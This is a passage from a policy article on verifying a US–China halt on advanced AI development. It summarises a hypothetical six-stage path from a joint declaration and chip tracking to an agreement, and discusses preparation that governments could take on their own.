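Delay before the decision would also make verification harder. *The Closing Window* (2026), another paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread, the supply chain to become less concentrated, and AI to speed up its own development. All three would increase the amount inspectors have to find and reduce the time they have to do it.

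### Moving work ahead of the decision

An appendix to Scher and colleagues' draft outlines six stages that could lead to a halt and eventually out of it:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on AI, while both countries begin to track chips and fund research on verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels. Each country reports confidentially every year on its most consequential AI systems and the data centres that run them, and gives notice of its largest training runs.
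3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects.
6. The world introduces superintelligence under continued safeguards.

The appendix gives no dates, and Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The first three stages contain most of the work that the timetables put after the decision. If governments had already exchanged lists of data centres and tested their tools, they would only need to settle and approve the remaining rules. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither government has announced a declaration of its chips to the other.

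Going through the stages in order could take years. A weak early agreement may also stay weak, as the Biological Weapons Convention has so far. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that registering chips in steps would give states more opportunities to hide some. But an early stage can be short, as it was with the Stockholm Document.

Some preparation does not need the other country's consent. Either government could fund the tools, train inspectors and count the chips on its own territory. IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them. That would help check a future declaration, although China would have reason to see it as spying.
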